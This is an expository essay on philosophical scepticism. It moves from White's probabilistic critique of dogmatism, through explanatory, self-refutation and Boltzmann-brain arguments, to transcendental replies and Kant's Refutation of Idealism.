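*Problems for Dogmatism* (White, 2006) applies probability to a more modest sceptical hypothesis, a fake hand that looks exactly like a real one. For example, before I look at the end of my arm, I might give a probability of 0.50 to a real hand that looks like one, 0.49 to no hand and no appearance of one, and 0.01 to a fake that looks real. I then look, and there seems to be a hand.

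Looking eliminates the possibility I had given a probability of 0.49. The probabilities of the two that remain must now add up to 1, so I divide each by their sum, 0.51. The probability of a real hand rises from 0.50 to about 0.98, and that of a fake rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. I am now much more confident that I have a hand, but slightly *less* confident that I am not looking at a fake, since that probability has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.98. So looking cannot be what rules out the fake, because a fake would have looked the same.

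White also gives an example, which Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* repeats. While I sleep, you draw one of three cards at random and follow the instruction on it. The instructions are to replace my hands with fakes, to leave them alone, and to cut them off and leave the stumps. When I wake, the chance that I don't have fake hands is 2/3. Then I lift my arm and see what looks like a hand. That rules out the stumps, so the chance that I don't have fakes falls to 1/2.

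White argues that because a real hand is not a fake, I can't be more confident that this is a real hand than that it isn't a fake. Looking has only lowered my confidence that it isn't a fake. So if I end up justifiably confident that I have a hand, I must have been confident before looking that I was not about to see a fake. White concludes that I need some justification for ruling out a fake that does not come from looking.

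This doesn't make White a pessimist, since 0.98 is a very high probability for a belief. But the 0.98 depends on my starting probabilities, as the following figures show. In each row, the remaining 0.49 is assigned to having no hand and seeing none.

| Real hand before the look | Fake before the look | Real hand after | Fake after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
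| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Looking at the hand doesn't change the ratio between real hand and fake, because both predict the same appearance. Someone who starts with the middle row makes the assumption that Rinard found in the sceptic's argument, and someone who starts with the bottom row ends up thinking that they are probably wrong. With fake hands, the top row is the sensible one because convincing fakes are rare. But I know they are rare from a lifetime of seeing hands. If I used such observations to argue that vats are rare too, I would be relying on the perception that the sceptic questions.

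### Pryor's answer: seeing is reason enough

The philosopher James Pryor defends a view he calls dogmatism. On this view, when I seem to see a hand, my experience gives me some justification for believing that there is a hand, and this justification does not rest on my justification for anything else. It can be defeated, for example if I learn that someone has drugged me, but I don't have to show in advance that nobody has.

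This fits the way people talk. If someone asks why I think there is an apple on the table, I say that I can see it, and it would be odd to add that I have reasons to trust my eyes. Some other beliefs do need that kind of support. When my laptop's indicator reads 0%, I am justified in believing that the battery is flat only because I also have reason to trust the indicator. Pryor denies that I need similar background reasons to be justified in believing there is a hand in front of me when I see one.

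White's calculation seems to refute Pryor, but Moretti argues that it leaves out the evidence Pryor has in mind. The calculation begins when I learn that *it appears to me* that there is a hand. That is a belief about my own mind, and a fake hand would make it true. The experience itself represents that there is a hand, which is incompatible with the hand being fake. Moretti therefore thinks the experience could lower my confidence that the hand is fake, even if the belief about the experience raises it.

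Imagine a room with two red walls and two white ones, where a hidden red lamp makes one of the white walls look red. I turn to a random wall with my eyes shut, and when I open them, the wall looks red. For a moment, this may justify me in believing that it is red. But once I reflect that it *looks* red, I can work out that three of the four walls would look red and only two of those are red, so my confidence that it is red should be 2/3. Moretti concedes that this calculation overrides the experience whenever I am able to do it. Dogmatism might then explain how a small child can have justified beliefs about apples, but the concession matters for anyone comparing their experiences with those of the genius's victim, because they are already reflecting on how things appear.

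The dogmatist can reply that the calculation needs a starting probability for the hypothesis that we are brains in vats, and that without evidence about vats there isn't one. If so, nothing overrides the experience. Moretti thinks whether this reply works depends on whether something other than perception, such as how well a hypothesis explains things, can supply the starting probability. If it can, dogmatism probably doesn't help against the sceptic.

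Silins offers a compromise in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*. He agrees with Pryor that my experience directly justifies me in believing that I have hands, but denies that it justifies me in believing that I am not a handless brain in a vat. On his view, I am justified in believing that too, but I would have been even without this experience. This fits White's numbers well, since I was 99% confident that there was no fake before I looked, but it leaves open where the earlier justification comes from. Wright (2007), in *The perils of dogmatism*, rejects dogmatism as too problematic and points to his own proposal that people are rationally entitled to some assumptions without evidence. His critics suspect that this entitlement is merely practical. It might be sensible to assume that I am not in a vat without this being any more likely to be true.

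### Whether the ordinary world is the better explanation

The American philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Michael Huemer try to give a reason for believing that the ordinary world is real. In 1990 Vogel compared the ordinary world with a computer whose files stand for objects. In the ordinary world, two cups can't be in the same place at the same time. This follows from what cups and places are, so it needs no further explanation. In the computer, each cup is a file that includes a number for its position. Nothing about files prevents two of them from having the same number, so the program needs an extra rule. A computer that mimics the world perfectly will need many such rules, and Vogel concludes that the ordinary world explains our experience more simply.

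Huemer argued in 2016 that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis predicts our experience badly. Scientists could give a brain in a vat almost any experiences, including flashing colours and complete nonsense, whereas a person with working senses in an ordinary world should have roughly the coherent experiences we do have. Suppose, for illustration, that the two hypotheses start out equally probable, and that the scientists are equally likely to choose any of a thousand kinds of experience, only one of which resembles ordinary life. Suppose also that an ordinary world would certainly produce that kind. Then having that kind of experience lowers the probability of the vat hypothesis from a half to about one in a thousand.

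The sceptic can respond by specifying that these scientists *want* to imitate an ordinary life. That version predicts our experience perfectly, just as White's fake-hand hypothesis predicts the look of a hand. But it is only one of the thousand things the scientists might have wanted, so Huemer can say that its prior probability is a thousandth of that of the general vat hypothesis.

A sceptic can reject the starting probabilities in both replies. Perhaps anyone who builds a vat would be interested in ordinary lives. The sceptic can also ask why a simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true. Simple theories have often done well in the past, but I know this through observation and memory, which the sceptic doubts. Rinard's sceptic can deny that the ordinary world is simpler, or that being simpler makes it more worthy of belief. Descartes' genius looks simple, with one mind and one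 purpose, though a defender of Vogel will answer that the genius's plans have to be as complicated as the world he imitates.

I think the explanatory replies give a reason to believe in the outside world to anyone who already favours simpler theories, as nearly everyone does outside debates about scepticism. They can't compel a sceptic who refuses to count simplicity in a theory's favour, but that sceptic will have trouble limiting the refusal to theories about the outside world.

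### From the outside world to memory and reasoning

Rinard tries to show that the refusal spreads until the sceptic can no longer believe their own conclusion. She begins with a variant of the being created a moment ago, a brain in a vat that is kept alive for only one minute. It has all my apparent memories, which on the sceptic's view are my only basic evidence about the past. If neither hypothesis is favoured at the outset, I have no justification for most of my beliefs about the past. Someone who accepted the argument about the outside world has no good reason to reject this one, because it has the same form.

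Rinard also applies scepticism about the past to reasoning. Most proofs in mathematics and most interesting arguments in philosophy are too long to hold in one's head at once. By the time we reach the conclusion, we only seem to remember going through the earlier steps. Suppose Candace works carefully through a long argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. She can no longer recall the steps, and she has no other reason to believe the conclusion. Rinard thinks Candace should now suspend judgment about the conclusion. Scepticism about the past puts everyone in the same position with every long argument, so a sceptic about the past should conclude that nobody can justifiably believe anything on the basis of long arguments.

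But that conclusion itself rests on a long argument. A sceptic who accepts it holds a belief while also thinking it is not rational to hold it. Rinard compares this to Randall, who is sure that his evidence does not justify believing that the stock market will return 8% a year, but believes it anyway and invests his savings. If Randall is irrational, the sceptic is irrational for the same reason.

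The sceptic can't avoid the problem by having no opinion either. If they suspend judgment about whether long arguments can justify anything, they can't consistently be confident that they ought to, because they reached that view by a long argument. If they suspend judgment about that as well, they no longer have any idea why they are suspending judgment at all. If they then see their own hands and feel inclined to believe in them, they have no argument left for resisting. Rinard further assumes that there is always some attitude it is rational to take, and concludes that rationality requires people to believe that scepticism is false.

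Rinard considers an objection about someone just like us who could hold the whole argument in mind at once. For that person the argument would be short and would not undermine itself, so perhaps they would be a sceptic, and perhaps we should defer to them. She replies that deferring would require a long argument, which would put us back in the sceptic's position.

Her argument works only against "I have no good reason to believe". It doesn't refute the milder conclusions, because a person can rationally believe the conclusion of a long argument while admitting that they aren't certain of it, or even, like the woman with the lottery ticket, that they don't strictly *know* it. The argument also doesn't identify which of the sceptic's premises is false, and it depends on principles about memory and rational belief that some philosophers reject.

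Crispin Wright had made a similar charge in 1991, in *Scepticism and Dreaming: Imploding the Demon*. The dream sceptic argues that I can't perceive anything while I am dreaming, and that I have no warrant for thinking that I am not dreaming. Wright described a state that rules out reasoning as dreaming rules out perceiving. A person in this state has the impression of following an argument but is rambling. By the sceptic's own method, nobody has warrant for thinking that they are not in this state. So nobody has warrant for any conclusion they have reached by reasoning, including scepticism. Rinard notes that Wright sets up the sceptical argument in an unusual way and that a more common version avoids his criticism.

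### How a sceptic can answer the charge

Sceptics have had a reply to the charge that their doubt undercuts itself since antiquity. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus compared his arguments to a purgative that leaves the body along with what it expels, and to a ladder that one knocks over after climbing it. An argument may use premises only to refute them. A mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number, without believing it, to show that the supposition leads to a contradiction. Similarly, a sceptic can borrow premises about evidence and knowledge from people with ordinary beliefs. If those premises also undermine memory and reasoning, that is a problem for the people who hold them rather than for the sceptic.

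This works well in a debate, but it is less useful to a reasoner who is alone with the genius and has to decide what to believe. A contradiction means they must give up at least one premise, but instead of the belief in the fire, they could just as well give up the claim that all their evidence consists of appearances.

In 2012, Jessica Wilson argued that scepticism defeats itself in a different way. Before meeting the sceptic, I assert that the outside world exists. Afterwards I can assert only that I doubt whether it exists. But a second sceptic can raise the same challenge about my state of mind, and then I can assert only that I doubt whether I doubt it. The regress is endless, and Wilson argues that the only principled place to stop is before the first doubt.

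Stoneham and Sullivan-Bissett (2017) reply in *Another Failed Refutation of Scepticism* that the sceptic doesn't have to report an attitude of doubt, and can just say that whatever attitude I have to the outside world isn't knowledge. They also argue that if a second sceptic adds that I don't know this either, the result is a series of modest corrections, like those of a scientist who gives up one theory after another as new data come in.

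They also argue that an endless series would not help Wilson. If the series leaves no stable way to be a sceptic, it may leave no stable way to be a non-sceptic either, since the step into doubt could still be rationally required. At most, one would have a practical reason to pretend to have refuted the sceptic.

Finally, they doubt that the second sceptic can get started. One of the first sceptic's premises is that I can't know that I am not undetectably deceived. For the genius to deceive me about this premise, I would have to be undetectably deceived in thinking that undetectable deception is possible, which hardly makes sense.

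The reply about knowledge seems right to me, and it fits the limit on Rinard's argument, which is that saying "I do not know" is not self-defeating. The claim that non-scepticism is just as unstable is more doubtful. Rinard answers a similar worry by pointing out that someone who has been through the sceptical argument once has learned where it leads. They can find its premises plausible the next time and still decline to accept them.

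### Universes full of deceived brains

The idea that I am probably wrong depends on the world really containing a great many deceived reasoners. Some cosmological theories appear to predict such a world. Given enough time, particles moving at random will fall into any arrangement, including that of a conscious brain full of false memories. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

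Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, begins with Descartes' demon and then estimates how many Boltzmann brains, which form at random, there would be. They form at a rate of only around e to the power of minus 10<sup>66</sup>, but a universe like ours might last for e to the power of 10<sup>122</sup> seconds, long enough for them to vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Some of them would have exactly my memories and experiences. By Elga's (2004) rule, if I live in such a universe, I am almost certainly one of them.

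Checking again doesn't help. If someone and their surroundings had just formed by chance, it would be very surprising for them to look again at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang and find it still there. But the overwhelming majority of observers who seem to remember checking twice would also have formed by chance.

Carroll calls these theories "cognitively unstable". I came to believe in a vast universe because of physics and astronomy. If I am a random brain, everything I think I know about those subjects got into my head by chance, so I have no reason to believe in the vast universe. He concludes that nobody can justifiably believe such a theory even if it is true, and that we should give it a starting probability of almost zero, "if only on pragmatic grounds".

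Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that this instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. Then you read on the label that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. Neither believing nor disbelieving the label seems stable, because if you believe it, you should distrust what you just read, and if you don't, you have no reason to distrust your eyes and so should believe it.

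But you can settle on an answer, and which one depends on what you believed beforehand. Suppose you were certain that the bottle had the right label and that your eyes could fail only if you took Labelscramble, the only hallucinogen around. Then you should be sure that you took it, because you could not have seen those words otherwise. What you saw is evidence that your eyes are failing *and* that they happen to be right this time. Suppose instead that bottles sometimes carry the wrong label, always with the name of a real drug, and that Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters. Then seeing a sensible description of a real drug is strong evidence that someone mislabelled the bottle and that you did not take Labelscramble.

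Elga then applies the same reasoning to the brains. If his earlier rule is wrong, I can believe that the universe is vast and that I am an ordinary human in it. If the rule is right, I need to compare how likely my evidence would be on each hypothesis. Random brains would have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, most of them presumably a jumble. A human in a small universe may therefore be vastly more likely to have my experiences than a random brain would be. If so, I should conclude that the universe is small, even though the astronomical evidence seems to suggest otherwise. Huemer made much the same point about vats.

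Elga also considers what happens if the astronomical evidence for a vast universe is so strong that a small one is no longer plausible. I should then take other strange hypotheses seriously as well, such as that I am insane or that every scientist I have heard of is an actor. My confidence would be spread over all of them, leaving little for the hypothesis that I am a random brain. I should conclude that I am a random brain only if my evidence were far more likely on that hypothesis than on *any* other, which Elga considers implausible. Even then, the belief would be stable, because I would have a reason for it that did not depend on trusting my memories of astronomy.

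A reasoner can't dismiss "I am probably wrong" just because it sounds self-defeating. They have to look at the probabilities, which favour the reasoner on most of Elga's assumptions. But Elga assumes that the reasoner can calculate, so Rinard's sceptic, who doubts whether they have been through any argument at all, could not use his calculation.

Philosophers of religion have recently revisited a worry very close to Descartes' own. In *Who Knows!*, Gel (2025) considers whether the evidence for a perfectly good creator supports a perfectly evil one equally well. An evil creator would probably enjoy deceiving people. Gel proposes that when two hypotheses are otherwise equal, we should prefer the one less likely to lead to radical scepticism. If my faculties have a 95% chance of being hopelessly unreliable on one hypothesis and a 5% chance on a second, I should choose the second. He finds this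 almost self-evident. Most people would certainly choose the same way, but like Carroll's near-zero starting probability, this principle may only give us a reason to *prefer* a hypothesis, and a sceptic will ask why the more comfortable hypothesis is more likely to be true.

### What has to stay fixed while one doubts

Wittgenstein argued in *On Certainty* that someone who tried to doubt everything would never get as far as doubting anything, because "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty". If I suspect that my watch is wrong, I check it against the station clock without doubting that I can read a clock or that I am at the station. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn.

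Wright (2018), in *Facts and certainty*, treats the strongest sceptical arguments as genuine paradoxes, which must therefore involve presuppositions that we are free to replace. He thinks *On Certainty* may point to a better, unified way of replacing them. A sceptic can accept much of this, because holding something fixed while I doubt something else doesn't make it true. Descartes also held some things fixed, since he never doubted that he was having experiences or that he understood his own thoughts about fires and hands.

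Wittgenstein questioned whether Descartes could keep that much. He remarked that someone who is not certain of any fact cannot be certain of the meaning of their words either. If I seriously doubt whether there have ever been hands, it is no longer clear what I mean by "hand" or what I am doubting.

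## The transcendental reply: a victim without thoughts cannot be deceived

Wittgenstein's remark about the word "hand" concerned the person who doubts, but a similar difficulty affects the victim. The man whom the genius created in an empty void supposedly believes that he is sitting by a fire. But he has never encountered a fire, and nobody has ever told him about one, so it is hard to say what makes his belief a belief about *fire*. If nothing does, he has no false belief about a fire, and the genius has failed to deceive him.

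Philosophers who give the transcendental reply generalise this point. They attack the reasoner's first step, the judgement that the victim is deluded and ignorant. If they are right, the victim is not someone who has beliefs like the reasoner's yet knows nothing, so the reasoner has no reason to begin the comparison.

### The argument in steps

1. To be deceived about the world is to represent it as being some way that it is not.
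2. A being can represent the world only if it meets certain conditions.
3. The victim does not meet those conditions.
4. So the victim does not represent the world.
5. So the victim is not deceived, and is no more ignorant of the world than a stone is.

To represent the world is to have a belief, an experience or an apparent memory according to which things are a certain way, whether or not they are that way.

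The last line may seem odd, because a stone knows nothing and in that sense is completely ignorant. Defenders of the reply can agree that the victim knows nothing either. But the reasoner was afraid of having a full set of convincing beliefs that do not amount to knowledge, and a stone has no beliefs. This also answers Murphy and Kraft, who located the threat in beliefs, true or false, that fall short of knowledge, because the victim has no beliefs either.

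Representing the world obviously requires something, so the second premise is uninformative on its own. A defender has to add a theory of content, which explains what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Philosophers have proposed that thought requires causal contact with its objects, the company of other speakers, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or coping with one's surroundings. The condition a defender chooses has to exclude the victim without excluding ordinary people. Requiring people to have touched whatever they think about would rule out the victim's thoughts about fires, but also astronomers' thoughts about Neptune. Requiring only a brain in the right state would allow the astronomers' thoughts, but also the victim's.

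The third premise is most plausible for the man in the void. A lifelong brain in a vat has at least interacted with a computer, which some theories may count as contact with something it could think about. A recent victim is an even harder case for the premise. *Epistemic Angst Intellectual Courage and Radical Scepticism* points out that someone whose brain goes into a vat after an ordinary life keeps many true beliefs, such as that London is the capital of England and that cats are mammals. The vat mainly threatens beliefs about what is in front of the person now. Such a victim plainly has thoughts about the world, so a reasoner who fears that someone took their brain last night needs a different answer.

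### Why defenders call it transcendental

The name "transcendental" comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, a transcendental argument typically starts from a fact about our mental lives that the sceptic accepts, such as that we have experiences. It then claims that this fact would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. Kant argued from awareness of one's own mental states to the existence of objects in space.

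The reply's second premise, that nobody can think about the world without having had contact with it, is a claim of this kind. If it is true, then the victim, who has had no contact, has no thoughts about the world. It also follows that a reasoner who does have such thoughts has had contact with a world. The first inference only removes the sceptic's example, while the second is far more ambitious because it would prove that there is a world outside the reasoner's mind.

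Both inferences are attractive because they don't depend on weighing probabilities. A sceptic who refuses to count simplicity in a theory's favour can reject Vogel's case for the ordinary world, but can't so easily deny that people have experiences, since the original worry was that those experiences might be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that a transcendental argument doesn't work against a sceptic who grants no starting point or who doubts the laws of logic. It suggests that such extreme scepticism may be of little interest, because the sceptic seems unwilling to engage with anyone.

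The conditions in the second premise must be necessary for thought in any possible situation. People can see a fire only if light within a certain range of wavelengths reaches their eyes, but the defender cannot use this fact. People learned it through observation, which the sceptic doubts, and the laws of nature might be different in a world that an all-powerful spirit controls.

It is not obvious how anyone could know such a claim. Putnam described his own procedure as neither empirical nor quite a priori, meaning that it neither simply rests on observation nor is fully independent of it. *Transcendental Epistemology* (2024) argues that the key premise of a transcendental argument is necessary but a posteriori, meaning that people need experience to know it. The usual example is that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Chemists had to discover this, but many philosophers think that nothing with a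 different composition could have been water. If the second premise is like that, anyone who defends it against a skeptic relies on experience, which the skeptic distrusts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that a sceptic who doubts perception and memory because they are fallible has little reason to put more trust in our judgements about what thought requires. The defender could try to show that those judgements are reliable, but the same considerations would probably vindicate perception and memory too, making a transcendental argument unnecessary.

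This difficulty is more serious for the proof that there is a world than for the attack on the sceptic's example. A sceptic who says that the man in the void has beliefs about fires is also claiming that thought doesn't require any contact with the world. Both sides therefore need to explain how they know what thought requires. But the sceptic may answer that the possibility of a deceived victim is enough for doubt, and the defender can only rule out that possibility with a theory of content that is independently convincing.

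### Cartesian and Kantian doubt

The American philosopher James Conant, who is closely associated with this reply, explains its motivation by distinguishing Cartesian doubt from Kantian doubt. Kant was not a sceptic, but Kantian doubt is named after him because it concerns a problem he tried to solve.

Conant takes his example from the First Meditation, where Descartes has the experience of sitting by the fire in his dressing gown. A Cartesian doubter asks whether he is really wearing it or lying undressed in bed. A Kantian doubter asks how he can have an experience *of a dressing gown* at all, whether he is awake or asleep.

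One of Conant's three formulations of the contrast between Cartesian and Kantian doubt concerns actual and possible experience. The Cartesian doubter assumes that experience of a dressing gown is possible and asks whether Descartes is actually perceiving one, while the Kantian doubter asks what makes such experience possible. Another formulation concerns being so and seeming so. It seems to Descartes that he is wearing a dressing gown, and the Cartesian doubter asks whether he is. The Kantian doubter asks how things can even *seem* to be one way or another.

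One formulation distinguishes Cartesian doubt about whether an experience is true from Kantian doubt about how it can be about anything at all. The second doubt concerns what philosophers call "objective purport", which an experience has if it presents the world as being some way, even wrongly. Wright (2008) notes that John McDowell begins a transcendental argument from this feature but draws an unusual conclusion. McDowell concludes that perceiving consists in directly taking in how the things around one are, not that the world contains fires or dressing gowns.

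Conant says that Cartesian doubt takes for granted what Kantian doubt questions. Nobody can ask whether an experience of a dressing gown is misleading without assuming that it is an experience of a dressing gown. Cartesian doubters are like a walker on a beach who finds marks in the sand that look like the words "bridge closed" and asks only whether to believe them. If the waves made the marks by accident, there is no message, and it would be a mistake to call the marks false when the bridge turns out to be open.

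Conant also remarks that the evil genius doubt, taken far enough, becomes a Kantian doubt. The earlier steps in Descartes' argument show how this could happen. A man who dreams of his dressing gown has worn one on other evenings, so there is no puzzle about what he is dreaming of. Even the painter in Descartes' comparison needs real colours. The genius removes colours, shapes and every dressing gown that ever existed. Descartes still says that he *seems* to be wearing one, though he has removed everything that could have given him the idea. This does not trouble him because he assumes that he understands his own ideas wherever they came from.

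The reply is aimed at the idea that *every* experience might have been a dream from the start. It does not rule out the possibility that one's present experience is a dream. A woman who has lived among fires for forty years can dream of one tonight and mistake it for a real fire, because her past experience of fires makes the dream about fire.

Conant draws the same contrast outside the theory of perception. When a man groans, a Cartesian doubter asks whether the man is in pain or only pretending, while a Kantian doubter asks how a noise from a human body can express pain, or even a pretence of pain.

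In the *Introduction* to a collection on scepticism, Conant and Kern say that Kant hoped to defeat scepticism about the outside world by undermining its basic premise. The contributors disagree about what that premise is. Many critics think the sceptic's standard for knowledge is too high for limited beings like us. Kern thinks the standard is right, but that the sceptic has misunderstood how people are limited.

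The sceptic takes the deepest human limitation to be that people can make mistakes. Kern argues that a deeper one is that people depend on the world to affect their senses before they can have any beliefs about it, true or false. The genius story needs a victim who can make mistakes but does not depend on the world in this way, since he has the thought of a fire without any help from fires. If Kern is right, no human being could be like that. But a sceptic can agree that people normally get their ideas through the senses and still deny that this is the only possible way, so Kern's diagnosis also needs a theory of what gives thoughts their content.

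### Three ways for the story to be incoherent

Defenders of the reply often call the sceptical scenario incoherent, and they can mean three things by it.

Proponents of this reply may mean that the description of the victim contradicts itself. A country that has never had money cannot be full of forged banknotes, because a forgery has to imitate something. Similarly, if beliefs about the world require contact with it, a man who has never had any such contact cannot falsely believe that he is by a fire. The contradiction is not obvious, and someone who denies that these beliefs require contact will not find one.

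The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains a separate objection to the genius story. Materialists who think that a mind is a complex physical system call the story impossible because they deny that anyone could have a mind in a world without matter. The sceptic can answer them by replacing the bodiless victim with a brain in a vat. This does not answer the transcendental reply, because a lifelong brain in a vat has had no more contact with fires than a bodiless mind has.

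"Incoherent" may instead mean that the sceptic cannot meaningfully state the doubt. This charge concerns the sceptic's words, not the victim's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to Aristotle's answer to people who deny that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. If they mean anything by their denial, they mean it *as opposed to* the contrary view, so they already rely on the principle they reject. On one reading, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar charge against the sceptic, who "pretends to accept a conceptual scheme" of lasting objects in space while rejecting something the scheme requires. If this charge is right, the doubt needs no answer. But the charge doesn't prove that there are any fires, and a reasoner may suspect that their situation could be just as bad even if nobody can put the worry into words.

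Finally, a defender may mean that the thought "I am a victim" can never be true when anyone thinks it. For example, "I do not exist" is false whenever Descartes thinks it, because he has to exist to think it, even though a world in which he was never born involves no contradiction. Putnam argues that "I am a brain in a vat" has a similar defect. In his version of the story, when a lifelong brain in a vat seems to say these words, they have a different meaning from the English sentence, and what they mean is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not yet show that the speaker is outside a vat, since the brain's sentence is false even though it *is* in one.

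If the numbered argument succeeds, it establishes the first charge, and the third follows, because a victim without thoughts about the world cannot think truly that it is a victim. But the third charge can hold without the first. Putnam suggests that the brain's word "vat" might refer to its own vat-like experiences or to features of the computer program. A brain that thinks about those things has thoughts, even if none of them is the thought that it is in a vat.

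### What is left of the victim

If the sceptic's story contradicts itself, as the first charge holds, there could be no such victim, and it is strange to say that he fails to meet the conditions for representing the world. Defenders of the charge can solve this problem by removing from the sceptic's description of the victim whatever produces the contradiction. The man in the void then does not believe that he is by a fire, seem to feel its warmth or seem to remember his breakfast.

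That leaves a human body in empty space and a genius stimulating its brain. The neurons are active as they would be in someone looking at a fire. The lips may even produce the sounds "What a lovely fire", but the sounds express no thought, just as the marks that the waves made in the sand were not a message. The genius still intends to deceive, but a body without thoughts cannot be deceived. Similarly, the lifelong brain in a vat is reduced to living tissue in a tank that exchanges signals with a computer. The transcendental reply does not rule out the existence of such things.

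The scaled-back story also suggests why the original seemed coherent. It is natural to describe the man's brain as being in the same state as that of someone looking at a fire. The storyteller, who has seen fires, then slides from "his brain is in that state" to "he seems to see a fire". Defenders of the reply accept the first description and reject the second.

Scaling back works less well for Descartes' own victim, a mind without a body in a world without matter. This victim has no neurons that could still be described once its thoughts and experiences are gone. Descartes held that the whole nature of a mind is to think, so on his view nothing would be left for the genius to deceive.

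How many thoughts the victim loses depends on the theory of content. If thoughts about fires require contact with fires, the man in the void can't have them, but this gives no reason to deny that he can think that he exists or that two and three make five. If having any thoughts at all requires other people, he loses these too. Some philosophers also believe in sensations that are not about anything, such as a bare feeling of warmth. The reply concerns only representation, so it leaves open whether the victim has them. If he did, he would feel something, unlike a stone, but he still would not take the warmth to come from a fire.

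On this argument, the only victim the reasoner can compare themselves with is a body or brain that has no thoughts about the world. To fear being such a victim, they would have to doubt that they have thoughts about the world, which is a Kantian doubt and much stranger than the one they began with.

A sceptic can protest that the original story is easy to imagine from the inside. The reasoner only has to keep their present experience and suppose that nothing exists outside it. The defender can answer that the reasoner is imagining their *own* experience, which may be about fires only because they have lived among them. Supposing the fires away does not show that the experience would still be about fires. This answer is fair, but it only removes a reason to think the deceived victim is possible, while the defender wants to show that such a victim is impossible.

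Descartes, awake beside a real fire, and the man in the void have identical brains, and the two sides disagree about whether they must share any thoughts. Content internalists hold that they must, because at least some of what a person thinks depends only on what is going on inside them. Content externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history, so the two men's thoughts may differ. The transcendental reply needs an especially strong externalism, on which Descartes is thinking about a fire and his duplicate has no thoughts about the world at all. Many people will find it easier to believe that the duplicate is deceived, and the second premise can't persuade them by itself, because it is the claim they doubt.

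## Kant and Strawson on why inner experience needs outer objects

Immanuel Kant tried to show that the genius's victim could not exist, and his argument did not rely on a theory of what thoughts are about. He began with people's awareness that their experiences come in an order. He argued that nobody could be aware of this order without perceiving lasting things outside their own mind. If he was right, a victim whom the genius had always cut off from such things could not know that its pain came after its pleasure.

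Kant published this argument, the Refutation of Idealism, in the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). He aimed it at Descartes, who, as Kant read him, found the existence of objects in space "doubtful and indemonstrable". Kant thought it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of outer things on faith and had no proof to offer anyone who doubted it.

### The Refutation of Idealism

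Suppose a woman is enjoying a hot bath when she bangs her knee on the tap. She is aware that the pain followed a pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Kant's argument in five steps, which apply to her as follows:

1. She is aware that her mental states have an order in time, with the pleasure first and the pain second.
2. To be aware of this order, she must be aware of something that lasted from the pleasure until now.
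3. The lasting thing can't be her self, because she finds no lasting self when she looks inward. It can't be one of her sensations or ideas either, because these pass away.
4. So it is an object outside her, such as the bathtub.
5. So she doesn't first know her own mind and then work out that there is a world, because she couldn't have the first kind of awareness without the second. Her awareness of the world comes from experiences that are generally accurate, not from imagination.

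The fifth step reverses Descartes' order of argument. Descartes thought he could be certain of his own experiences while doubting everything else, and he then needed God to restore his knowledge of outer objects such as the fire and his robe. Kant replies that Descartes could not have known the order in which his experiences occurred without the world he was doubting.

All the woman has now is a pain and a memory of a pleasure. Both are present states, and neither is marked with a time. She can place the pleasure and the pain in time by relating them to a bathtub that was there throughout, since she felt the pleasure while lying back in it and the pain when she sat up. Without anything that lasted, it is hard to see how she could tell a memory of an earlier pleasure from a pleasant idea she is having now.

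A sceptic can object even to the first step. Descartes' own certainty covered only the present moment. A being created a moment ago could have a pain and an apparent memory of a pleasure that never happened, so it would not be *aware* that one followed the other. A sceptic who doubts memory will therefore grant only that it seems to the woman that her pain followed a pleasure.

The third step may also have a gap. The woman might have had a ringing in her ears since before the bath, and that would be a sensation that has lasted long enough. Kant's defender can answer that she would have to recognise it as the same ringing she heard earlier, which raises the original problem again.

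The fourth step is the weakest. If being "aware of" something lasting implies that it exists, a sceptic has no reason to accept the second step. If it implies only that something *seems* to have lasted, the fourth step doesn't follow. A dreamed bathtub, which the genius could easily supply, would do just as well for placing the pleasure and the pain if it seemed to stay where it was. Kant would say that imagination can't be the original source of the bathtub, because people get even the material of their inner lives from outer things. But this is very close to the claim that people can seem to see a fire only if they have had contact with one, and a sceptic will want an argument for it.

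It is also unclear why the lasting thing has to be in space. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson explored a related question in *Individuals* (1959), asking whether a listener in a world of nothing but sounds could refer to things that exist independently of being heard. As Tony Cheng explains in *Transcendental Epistemology*, Strawson held that sounds are not spatial in themselves, and introduced a "master-sound" as a framework for placing the others. Gareth Evans read him as concluding that such reference requires space, while Paul Snowdon took him to hold the opposite. If a listener could refer to such things without space, Kant might be entitled to claim that something lasting exists outside the mind, but not that it is in space.

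Even if every step of the argument succeeds, the evil genius may have only recently begun deceiving the woman. Kant concludes only that her experiences are *generally* accurate, and that would still be true if most of them came before the deception began.

### Whether the proof needs Kant's own idealism

Kant was also an idealist, though of a different kind. His transcendental idealism holds that people can know objects in space and time only as they appear through human ways of perceiving and thinking, never as they are in themselves. If the Refutation relies on this doctrine, it may not satisfy a sceptic, who never denied that bathtubs appear to people but asked whether they exist apart from how they appear.

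Transcendental idealism does not appear in any of the five steps. Many philosophers like the Refutation for this reason, since they hope the argument can succeed without it. Kant's somewhat similar argument in the first edition of the *Critique* (1781) relied more heavily on his idealism. Some readers even wonder whether the Refutation undermines his idealism.

The doctrine helps explain how anyone could know the premises. It seems remarkable that a philosopher could work out what the world has to contain just by reflecting on experience. Kant could say that people know in advance how things must appear to them because their own ways of perceiving and thinking help determine how things appear.

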